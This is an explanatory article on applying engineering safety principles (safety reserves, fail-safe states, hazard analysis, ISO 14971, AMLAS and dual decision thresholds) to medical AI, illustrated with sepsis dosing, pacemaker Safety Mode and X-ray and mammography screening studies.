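# Safe-design principles for AI in healthcare: safety reserves, fail-safe behaviour and procedural safeguards

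## Four engineering strategies for safety and what they mean in medicine

Safe-design principles are general rules that engineers follow to limit the harm a machine does when something goes wrong, including things that nobody foresaw. Engineers developed them for boilers, bridges, railways and chemical plants, where a failure could kill. Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, to warn that a patient may have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), to set insulin doses and to answer patients' questions, and all of these programs are sometimes wrong. *Artificial intelligence in health care* counts medicine among the safety-critical fields, where a technical failure can injure someone directly.

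Making the program more accurate helps, but accuracy is not the same as safety. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on software that uses machine learning, illustrates the difference with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a pressurised tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that lets gas out protects people better, even on a tank with thinner walls. The chapter treats every machine-learned model as an unreliable part, so its approach to safety covers the system around the model, which in a hospital means the other software, the staff and their routines.

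### Four ways to protect people

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorts them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

Inherently safe design means removing a hazard instead of controlling it. A builder who uses fireproof material does not need to keep flammable material cool. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) recommends this as the first step, before trying to enclose or manage the danger. In medicine, a program that advises on drugs could be built so that it cannot recommend a particularly dangerous one.

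A safety reserve is a deliberate margin between the demands expected on a system and those it can withstand. The usual example is a bridge that can carry twice its heaviest expected load. A dosing program has a reserve if its highest permitted dose is well below the dose that would harm the patient.

Fail-safe behaviour, which Möller and Hansson call "safe fail", is the tendency of a system to enter a harmless condition when it fails. Engineers call this condition the system's safe state. For a train, the safe state is standing still, so a train with a dead man's handle stops if the driver lets go of the handle, for example by falling asleep.

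Procedural safeguards lie outside the machine's core function. They include training, audits, maintenance and posted warnings, such as the weight-limit sign at the end of a bridge. The sign cannot stop a driver who ignores it, and all procedural safeguards share this weakness. In a hospital, they include human review, regular checks on the software's results and a rule about who may switch the software off.

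The categories overlap in practice. When a program stops and passes a case to a nurse, stopping is fail-safe behaviour and the nurse's training is a procedural safeguard, and neither helps the patient much without the other.

A safety reserve can be expressed as a ratio, called a safety factor, or as a difference, called a safety margin. If a bridge would collapse under 60 tonnes and the heaviest expected load is 30, the factor is 2 and the margin is 30 tonnes. Now suppose one drug becomes toxic at 10 mg and doctors give 5 mg, while another becomes toxic at 1 mg and doctors give 0.5 mg. Both have a safety factor of 2, but the margins are 5 mg and 0.5 mg, so an accidental extra milligram is harmless with the first drug and toxic with the second. A misplaced decimal point that multiplies the dose by ten makes both toxic. A designer therefore has to know what kind of error to expect before choosing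 the form and size of the reserve.

### Risk, uncertainty and the unsinkable ship

Hansson uses a distinction from decision theory to explain why engineers should keep safety reserves even if they can calculate how likely a failure is. Under risk, people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as they do at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, they do not know the probabilities, or know them too imprecisely, and they may not even know what the possible outcomes are. Choosing between two dinner parties is a decision under uncertainty. Hansson holds that almost every real decision is too, and that people who speak of known probabilities have usually chosen to simplify.

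When cars got better brakes, some drivers went faster or braked later, and no designer could have assigned a sensible probability to that reaction beforehand. Even for well-studied materials, engineers often have too few measurements to tell which of two statistical curves describes a material's strength. The two curves give similar estimates for ordinary samples but very different ones for the rare, very weak samples that break.

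In the standard account Hansson cites, a safety factor compensates for five things: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can help engineers estimate the first two but are of very little help with the other three. Those all involve the possibility that the engineers have made a mistake, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is wrong.

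Hansson argues that a ship should carry lifeboats even if it is believed to be unsinkable. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed that it could not sink, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and some 1,500 died. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the probability of sinking extremely low, and an economist calculates that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they are expected to save, money that would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson would still include the lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong, and without lifeboats the people on board would have no second line of defence if the ship sank.

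This is a strong argument for having some lifeboats, but it helps less in deciding how many to have or how much to spend on them. Hansson still sees a role for probability calculations, which in his view can "support, but never supplant" an engineer's judgment. The argument is harder to apply in medicine, because a medical safeguard may itself do harm. Lifeboats do not make a ship more likely to sink, but an extra alarm on a ward takes a nurse away from another patient, and an extra check can delay treatment. The warning against removing a later defence because an earlier one looks very good on paper still applies. A hospital could make this mistake if an AI did so well in trials that managers saw no reason to keep people who can do the job without it.

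### Why a low average error is not enough

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, took these ideas into machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines safety as the reduction of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, where an unwanted event counts as harmful only if its cost to people passes some threshold. Ordinary training aims at something narrower. Given examples from *m* patients, the computer looks for a rule *h* that makes the average error as small as possible:

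average error = (1/*m*) × [L(*h*(x₁), y₁) + … + L(*h*(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here x₁ is the information about the first patient, *h*(x₁) is the rule's prediction, y₁ is the right answer, and L is a penalty for the gap between the two, such as the squared difference.

Varshney finds several things missing from this. The patients in the training data may differ from those the program meets later, a problem known as distribution shift, and nobody may know how they differ. Some combinations of age, illness and history are so rare that the data contain no examples of them, so predictions for them depend entirely on assumptions built into the learning method. The average error also becomes stable only over a large number of predictions. If a clinic uses a model on a handful of patients, the worst possible error matters more to those patients than the average. The penalty L also measures only an abstract distance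 between numbers and doesn't account for death or disability.

A model that is right about 980 of 1,000 patients is 98% accurate whether its 20 mistakes fall at random or all fall on patients of one ward with an unusual scanner, and whether those mistakes are needless follow-up appointments or missed strokes. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* distinguishes an AI error, meaning an inaccurate output, from the harm that may or may not come to a patient. Researchers have often measured only the errors. According to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of 17 studies that tested conversational AI in healthcare found only one that reported patient safety outcomes.

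Varshney thinks only some uses of machine learning need this much care. A news website choosing its top story is what Varshney calls a Type B use: the system can learn from billions of clicks and be tested on millions of readers, and a bad choice does little harm. Diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing are Type A uses, where mistakes do real damage and the data are scarcer and less representative. Medicine today does not fit this division perfectly. A screening program may read hundreds of thousands of images, which makes its average performance more predictable but does not make a missed cancer any less serious.

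All four engineering strategies have a counterpart in Varshney's scheme:

- For inherently safe design, the developers use models simple enough for people to read, and leave out any input that does not cause the outcome.
- For safety reserves, they train the model to limit its worst-case error instead of its average error. They can also cap how much more harm it may do to one group of people than to another, at a ratio of 5 to 4, say.
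- For fail-safe behaviour, the model gives no answer when it is unsure and a person decides.
- For procedural safeguards, designers build screens that warn inexperienced users about mistakes, and publish code and data so that outsiders can audit them.

Readable models may score lower on familiar data, but people can check their rules for patterns that will not last. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a project in IBM's personnel department to predict which employees would resign. Because the team had insisted on readable rules, it noticed that some of them depended on contracts that had tied staff to IBM for a fixed time after it bought their company. That pattern held in the old data but would not hold in future, and an opaque model could have used it without anyone noticing. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that explaining an opaque model afterwards does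 not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

These are proposals with illustrations. Neither paper tried the strategies on patients, and Varshney calls the list far from fully developed.

### Counting mistakes among 1,000 patients

To judge a safeguard, one has to know what kinds of mistake it lets through. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, gives test results for a program that looks for signs of a collapsed vertebra on chest X-rays. It flagged 89.3% of the X-rays that showed such signs and correctly left alone 89.0% of those that did not. Suppose that a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the fracture. Rounded to whole patients, the result would look like this:

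| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 99 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 801 | 812 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the program flags, here 89 of 100. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 801 of 900. A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the positive predictive value, here 89 of 188, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, here 801 of 812, or almost 99%.

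Even when a program's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its predictive values depend heavily on how common the condition is. In the test, 272 of 589 X-rays were positive, a far higher share than in most clinics, and about 87% of the flags would have been correct. With 100 fractures per 1,000 patients, fewer than half would be. With only 10 per 1,000, the program would flag about 118 people, of whom about 9 (8%) would have a fracture, and a radiologist there would have good reason to start ignoring it.

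Most such programs produce a score and count it as positive only if it is above a chosen level, the operating threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 11 missed fractures but add to the 99 false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse.

### Programs that advise, sort or act

How much damage a mistake does depends on what stands between the AI's output and the patient. Some AI only advises, for instance by marking a suspicious area on a scan, and a doctor decides what to do about it. According to RAPS, most of the computer-aided detection devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) support a decision in this way rather than making the primary diagnosis.

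Other programs sort cases, moving urgent ones to the front of the queue. The US rule for software that sorts X-rays and scans, which FindLaw reproduces, says that the software works alongside the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases". The software may notify a doctor that an urgent image is waiting, but it does not remove any image from the queue. One such product is Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage. According to its clearance summary, available from Innolitics, chest X-rays with no identified anomaly go onto the worklist for routine review, as they would without the software.

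The rule is a good one because it keeps a backup in place, but a miss can still harm a patient, since moving one image forward moves others back. In the hospital described in the table, if radiologists read flagged images first, 11 patients with missed fractures wait behind 99 false alarms. The delay may not matter much for a fracture, but it could for bleeding in the brain.

A third group of programs acts without waiting for a person's approval. The main example in everyday use is software that adjusts an insulin pump, and researchers have worked on robots that tie knots and stitch tissue during surgery. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that handing a difficult case to a person works only if the person has time to examine it. When a program acts within milliseconds, the only option they see is something like the dead man's handle, which stops the operation in a reasonable manner.

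### When stopping is not safe

In medicine, the safe state depends on the treatment, and sometimes on the patient, because a patient's illness continues when the machine stops. A train, by contrast, can stop and leave everyone on it reasonably safe.

The University of Illinois lecture slides *Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety* use the example of a pump that gives morphine when a patient presses a button. An overdose can kill, so it is sensible to stop the pump if the oxygen sensor on the patient's finger shows trouble. The patient will be in pain but will go on breathing, whereas stopping a pacemaker could be fatal.

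Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers contain no AI, but they show that a planned safe state can be tolerable for some patients and potentially lethal for others. When critical components fail, the device switches to a reduced "Safety Mode". The FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* notice explains that three power resets within 48 hours trigger the mode, that it cannot be reversed, and that a manufacturing fault in some batteries made it more likely. In Safety Mode the device may be limited to simpler sensing and pacing, and pacing can be interrupted. The company advised doctors to replace the device immediately in patients at high risk from interrupted pacing, and without urgency in the rest.

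According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* notice, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem by 18 March 2026. The total does not separate interrupted pacing from other consequences, so it does not show how many people Safety Mode itself injured. A software update in August 2025, meant to keep the pacemakers out of Safety Mode during daily life, caused other unintended behaviour, and the company issued another update in March 2026 to correct it.

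A switch to a fail-safe mode can also go unnoticed. According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), only an office visit or remote monitoring could reveal that a device had entered Safety Mode. Medical AI has a similar problem. A program that warns of sepsis gives no alert when the patient is well, when it has missed the sepsis, or when it has crashed, so the nurse sees the same blank screen in all three cases unless something else tells them apart.

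Designers of AI systems often make handover to a person the safe state. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) suggests that software could respond to an anomaly by calling for human intervention. *SAFE_DTx*, a design for programs that deliver therapy digitally, has the software alert a clinician or caregiver if a patient reports suicidal thoughts, instead of attempting treatment. Both approaches are reasonable, provided that someone is available to respond. The fallback, meaning the person, simpler program or routine that takes over, needs staff, time and practice.

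For most medical AI, then, producing no output or taking no action is a safe state only if ordinary care can still take over. It usually can when the AI is a recent addition, but hospitals reorganise over time. People interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* described care pathways extensively redesigned around a particular AI, with scan results arriving in seconds, while the patient is still in the room, instead of several weeks. They worried about what would happen if the system broke down or its supplier went out of business, since another product could not easily replace it. If the hospital has given up the staff and appointments that the slower route needed, switching off the AI leaves those patients with nobody to read their scans.

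## Finding hazards and restricting what a system may recommend

Manufacturers and hospitals can look for hazards before a program reaches patients. In safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that could lead to harm if nobody controls it, and a hazard analysis is an organised search for hazards and their causes. The analysis should produce testable requirements.

### From a clinical danger to a test

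Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, analysed a program that recommends doses of two sepsis treatments, intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). They first mapped the workflow around the program. A doctor proposes a dose, sees the program's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then searched for hazards using the guide words omission, commission (doing something nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. Under "omission" they identified the hazard that a patient gets no vasopressor, and one of the hazards they identified under "incorrect" was a sudden change between one dose and the next.

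They analysed the sudden change in detail. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes of such a change, including a kinked line, a nurse's miscalculation and test results from the wrong patient. In one, the program recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

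The resulting requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice. The program chose among five vasopressor levels, and the team classed a jump between the lowest and highest as hazardous. Such a jump changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Among 2,160 patients whose records the team had kept out of training, clinicians had made such a jump in 60 (3%). A version of the program based on an earlier published design would have done so in 756 (35%).

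Jia and colleagues changed the program in two ways. They gave it the change from the previous dose as an extra input, and they added a term to the cost, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

added cost = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The term is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with any excess, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, 170 patients (8%) had a jump. The team considers the requirement met, which seems generous because 8% is almost three times the clinicians' rate and nobody had defined "close to" in advance. Still, the team found the 35% because they had decided beforehand what to count, and an average score would not have shown it.

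Engineers can also ask staff what a system needs to be safe. University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* lists requirements that interviews or simulations might produce for an autonomous infusion pump. For example, clinicians should be able to override the pump and should keep the skills to take over when it fails. The pump should also avoid causing alert fatigue, but nobody can test this until someone decides how many alerts are too many.

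### Design the hazard out, then protect, then inform

Once a manufacturer has found a hazard, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, ISO 14971, sets an order of preference for dealing with it. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains the three options:

1. Make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. An electrical device can have live parts that nobody is able to touch.
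2. If that is impossible, add protective measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as covers, barriers and alarms.
3. If the risk is still too high, give users information, including warnings, instructions and training.

For a dosing program, the first option could mean leaving dangerous doses off the list the program chooses from. The second could be an automatic check on each dose, and the third a warning in the manual. Information comes last because people can ignore it.

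The manufacturer must then verify that each control works and adds no new risk, and estimate the risk that remains. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer can weigh that risk against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must redesign the device, narrow its use or abandon it.

In June 2026 the standards body ISO (2026) published guidance on applying this process to devices that use machine learning, though it excludes large language models and generative AI. A final draft, available from SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, recommends a risk team much like the one in the sepsis study, with people who know the clinical workflow and people who know the algorithms. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the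 table of hazards but finds that the guidance rarely gives manufacturers thresholds or measurement methods.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for collecting the evidence, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, which run alongside the development of the model:

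1. **Scoping:** describe the whole system, its setting and its hazards, and decide what the learned part must do for safety.
2. **Requirements:** turn this into requirements on the model's performance and robustness.
3. **Data:** show that the data for training and testing suit those requirements.
4. **Learning:** train the model and justify the choices made on the way.
5. **Verification:** test the model against the requirements on separate data.
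6. **Deployment:** build the model into the system and check that the whole is still safe.

The process produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If a test fails, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS was meant for models that learn from a fixed set of examples with known answers. Nobody knows the right dose for sepsis, so dosing programs often use reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) has since adapted AMLAS's six stages to this kind of learning.

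### The AI Clinician and its four forbidden situations

The best-documented attempt to apply AMLAS to a dosing program concerns the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and their collaborators built to suggest fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. They divided each record into four-hour blocks, and the program assigned the patient in each block to one of 750 states. For each state, it estimates the value of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor, and recommends the action with the highest value. In the original version, the reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

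Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre linked to the project, announced when the system appeared that it had matched or improved on the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. The figure came from old records, and the developers had done little to check whether any of the system's advice was dangerous.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included several of the developers, made that check in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. With clinical experts, they defined four hazardous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They used mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure in the arteries, and central venous pressure, which is measured in the large veins near the heart and roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has. Both are in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

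| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: highest vasopressor dose | Arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C: no fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
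| D: highest fluid dose | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

They then changed the reward and retrained the model:

new reward = old reward − 30 for each decision that fits a scenario

They found the figure of 30 by trial and error, as a penalty large enough to change the model's behaviour.

Among 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions. (The rows of the table add up to more, presumably because one decision can fit two scenarios.) The original model would have made 20,079 and the modified one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. The original model had already achieved more than half of that reduction without the penalty. Retraining with the penalty removed another 1,150 unsafe recommendations, about 6% of the original model's total.

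The estimated value of the model's policy, meaning its whole set of recommendations, fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians' decisions. The drop does not mean that more patients would die, because, as Festor and colleagues point out, they scored the modified model under the harsher reward, which was bound to make its value look lower. Measuring the penalty's clinical effect would require scoring both models by survival alone. Even those scores would be estimates of how patients treated by clinicians might have fared under the models' recommendations. The researchers also did not assess whether the decisions they called unsafe led to worse outcomes.

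The definition of "unsafe" is also open to dispute. There is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure. When the team varied the cut-offs, the original model still did better than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, with no significant difference in C. A more serious problem is that some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably right. Clinicians more often left low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps by choice. Patients with certain kinds of brain haemorrhage may need unusually high pressure. Some dying patients, for whom doctors had stopped active treatment, probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a later simulation study, acknowledges that such labels can be challenged because sepsis treatment has no ground truth, though independent specialists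 had checked its own.

### A penalty or a block

A penalty lowers the model's score for an unsafe action but leaves the action available. If the records make that action look more than about 30 points better than the alternatives, the model will still recommend it. Grouping patients into 750 states may add to the problem, because patients on both sides of a blood-pressure cut-off can fall into the same state and get the same advice.

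A hard rule works differently. Before a recommendation appears, the software checks each action against the patient's actual measurements and chooses only from those that pass:

recommended action = the permitted action with the highest estimated value

A rule like this would by definition reduce the count of 18,929 to zero, provided that the measurements were available and at least one action passed. Automated insulin pumps use hard dose limits for similar reasons. Under ISO 14971, removing an action altogether is the first risk-control option, while a penalty that makes it rarer is closer to the second.

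The rule would also block the highest vasopressor dose for the rare patient who needs it, and a faulty pressure sensor could make it block the right treatment. In scenarios A and C, the hazard is that the patient goes untreated, so withholding a recommendation would not protect the patient, and the software would have to propose a treatment. Limiting dose changes to one level per step would eliminate the sudden jumps that Jia and colleagues counted, but it would slow the response to a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing.

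A sensible design could use both a hard rule against the few actions that almost no clinician would defend and a penalty for those that are usually wrong. In either case, doctors need a way to override the software and record why.

### What happened at the bedside

The next step for the AI Clinician was to run it on current patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to test it at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in "shadow mode", with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty. An ethics committee gave the plan a favourable opinion in January 2022. A trial registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah's *NCT05748301* (2023), reports that the team ran this test by showing batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. It also describes a second study, planned for February to June 2023, in which the system would run in real time beside patients in four London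 intensive care units. Doctors there would be asked whether the advice would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if the system were about to give its dose automatically. The entry, last updated in February 2023, contains no results and lists the study's status as unknown.

Evidence on similar systems is also mostly retrospective. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested one on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations improved on the original decisions overall, but it did significantly worse in complex cases. In an experiment, physicians overcame some of the poor advice. A simple blood-pressure cut-off is also hardest to defend in complex cases.

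Another program, from a study called OVISS, recommends when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. Lesnick, a clinician who summarised the study for the website JournalFeed, reports that the program would have recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the program's recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other differences. This is an association, and Lesnick does not think it should change practice yet. A randomised trial listed by the University of Aberdeen compares lower and higher thresholds for starting vasopressin. The trial does not involve AI, but it could show whether starting earlier helps, which can't be determined from old records.

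### Readable models and misleading inputs

Penalties and blocks work only against hazards that someone has thought of. Readable rules, which exposed a misleading pattern in IBM's staff data, can also reveal hazards that nobody anticipated.

The classic medical example comes from research in the 1990s on predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts that one program, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept many of them alive. Using the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

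A neural network, whose workings people could not read, had predicted deaths more accurately than logistic regression, a much simpler method. It scored 0.86 against 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what else the network had learned.

Varshney's advice to leave out inputs that do not cause the outcome is hard to apply to asthma, which raises a patient's risk but appears to lower it in the records. If developers delete asthma, the model may still understate these patients' risk because it treats them like everyone else. It may also recover the old pattern from a related input, such as an inhaler prescription. It may be safer to keep asthma in a readable model and correct its effect by hand, or to add a rule that these patients always see a doctor.

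Simple models can be less accurate, and a less accurate model also harms patients. A drop from 0.86 to 0.77 would put many more people in the wrong risk group. Part of the network's advantage may have been worthless, though, because its score came from the same records, in which asthma patients had already had intensive care, so the dangerous pattern counted as a correct prediction. The trade-off is also sometimes small. Caruana and colleagues built a newer kind of readable model that predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as the best opaque methods they tried, and it displayed the asthma effect on a graph that a doctor could inspect and change.

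This reply works best for tables of age, blood pressure and medical history, and much less well for scans, which contain millions of pixels. Even with tables, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that a supposedly readable model becomes hard to interpret when it has too many inputs for a person to grasp. A reader also needs to know how the ward treated patients, because someone unaware that asthma patients went straight to intensive care might have mistaken the rule for a medical discovery.

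## Safety margins in decision thresholds

Hard rules and penalties deal with known hazards, but a safety reserve should also help with unknown ones. An engineer can state a bridge's reserve in tonnes because the expected load and the breaking load are both weights. For a model that reads scans, the equivalent of load is how much a patient differs from those the model was trained on, and there is no unit for that difference.

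Developers therefore have to measure the reserve indirectly. They can set a limit on how much the model's error rate may rise at an unfamiliar hospital. More commonly, they set a stricter operating threshold than seems necessary, so that the model acts alone only in its clearest cases.

### Training for the worst hospital

Varshney has a formula for limiting how much a model gets worse. The symbol θ (theta) stands for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as which hospital the patients come from, how common the disease is there, or how many of the recorded diagnoses are wrong. R(*h*, θ) is the error rate of model *h* under condition θ, and R\*(θ) is the error rate of the best model developers could build if they knew θ. Training then looks for the model that makes one of these two quantities as small as possible:

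largest ratio = the maximum, over all θ, of R(*h*, θ) / R\*(θ)

largest difference = the maximum, over all θ, of R(*h*, θ) − R\*(θ)

The ratio is modelled on the safety factor and the difference on the safety margin, although here a smaller number is better. Some hospitals have blurry scans that no model could read well, so without dividing by R\* or subtracting it, training would concentrate on the hardest hospital even if no improvement were possible there.

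Suppose that a company has two models and will sell one of them to two hospitals, the first of which treats 90% of the patients:

| | Best achievable | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at first hospital | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Error at second hospital | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Average error | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Largest ratio | 1 | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Largest difference | 0 | 6 points | 1 point |

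Ordinary training would select A, which makes 37 mistakes per 1,000 patients against B's 41. Both of Varshney's measures favour B, because A makes two and a half times as many mistakes as necessary at the second hospital. Choosing B for its safety reserve therefore means accepting four more mistakes per 1,000 patients overall. A's lower average also depends on the mix of patients, and B would have the lower average if the first hospital's share fell below five in six.

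The ratio and the difference can rank models differently. A model that errs on 0.4% of patients where 0.1% is achievable has a ratio of 4 but adds only three mistakes per 1,000 patients. A model that errs on 30% where 20% is achievable has a ratio of 1.5 but adds 100. In medicine, the difference is usually the better guide because it measures how many more patients get a wrong answer.

The main weakness of this approach is that developers have to decide which conditions θ includes. If nobody thought of a new type of scanner, the model has no reserve against it. Developers also need data from each condition to estimate R\*, and they often have none from the hospitals that worry them most. An ordinary test does not reveal the problem, because test sets normally come from the same source as the training data. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes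 a model's error on a test set from its "operational error" in real use.

### Two cut-offs and a gray zone

A simpler method is to add slack to a finished model's threshold. A Danish team led by Louis Lind Plesner measured the effect of this slack using chest X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals, according to a release from the publisher, the Radiological Society of North America. The team set a commercial program to catch 98%, 99% or 99.9% of the X-rays with significant findings. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports that the program could then clear 52.7%, 47.1% or 24.5% of the unremarkable ones, respectively. Halving the miss rate from 2% to 1% therefore lowered the share cleared by only 5.6 percentage points, but reducing it further to 0.1% cut that share by about half.

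A 98% target is well above the sensitivity of the radiologists' own reports, which caught 87.2% of the X-rays with significant findings. When the team set the program to a sensitivity similar to the radiologists', it made more critical misses than the radiologists did. A program that replaces a reader therefore needs to be more sensitive than the reader, because its mistakes tend to be worse.

A single threshold forces a yes or no for every patient. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, propose using two, with a gap between them. They call the method SA-ROC, for "safety-aware receiver operating characteristic", after the standard curve that shows how sensitivity and false alarms change as the threshold moves. It works with any program that produces a score:

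1. Clinicians choose two reliability targets. One is the lowest positive predictive value they will accept for ruling a disease in, such as 95%. The other is the lowest negative predictive value they will accept for ruling it out, such as 99%.
2. The hospital runs the program on past patients whose diagnoses it knows.
3. Software tries every score as a possible cut-off. The upper cut-off is the lowest score for which the patients at or above it meet the rule-in target. The lower cut-off is the highest score for which the patients below it meet the rule-out target.
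4. For new patients, the AI may escalate a case by itself if the score reaches the upper cut-off, and may move it down the queue or clear it if the score is below the lower one. Between the cut-offs lies the gray zone, where a person has to review every case.

The method also measures how much work remains for people:

gray zone area = (share of healthy patients not ruled out) × (share of ill patients not ruled in)

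The area is 1 if the AI is not allowed to decide any case and 0 if it can rule out every healthy patient or rule in every ill one. In a simulation, two models that were equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones had areas of 0.34 and 0.71 when the clinicians' targets were 100%. The second model's scores for ill and healthy patients overlapped over a wider range.

Each target applies to a zone as a whole, so a zone can meet its target even if risk is concentrated near the cut-off. Suppose the 1,000 patients with the lowest scores include ten with cancer, nine of whom are among the 100 closest to the cut-off. The zone meets a 99% target, but 9% of those 100 patients have cancer and nobody will look at their scans.

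Kim and colleagues tried the method on two FDA-cleared breast-cancer programs, using 1,000 screening mammograms from women, 400 of whom had cancer. The first program had a higher area under the curve (AUC), 0.928 against 0.882. AUC is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. But with both targets at 100%, the second program ruled out cancer in 290 women and the first in 167. With targets below 95%, the first program did better and left fewer cases to people.

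The reversal can happen because AUC reflects how a program ranks all the patients, whereas a 100% rule-out target depends only on the woman with cancer who has the lowest score. The cut-off must not be above her score, so a program that ranks almost everyone well can still clear few people if it gives one cancer a very low score. A hospital that wants software for clearing normal scans should therefore ask how many it can clear at the required reliability, which AUC doesn't measure.

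Ruling out cases can also spare patients needless tests. The radiologists who originally read these mammograms had flagged many of the cases that the programs ruled out, and none of those women had cancer.

### What zero misses can prove

The second program missed no cancers among the 290 women it ruled out because the researchers set its cut-off to miss none. They used the same 1,000 mammograms to set the cut-off and to count the misses, so the result was not an independent test. If the hospital examined another 400 women with cancer, similar to the first 400, there would be an even chance that at least one scored lower than all of the first group, because the lowest score among the 800 is equally likely to be in either group.

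Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs near 100% rest on very few cases and may be unstable. They calculated a 95% confidence interval of 87 to 150 for the second program's lead of 123 cases by repeatedly resampling the same mammograms. Resampling cannot produce the event that would matter most, a cancer with a lower score than any in the original set.

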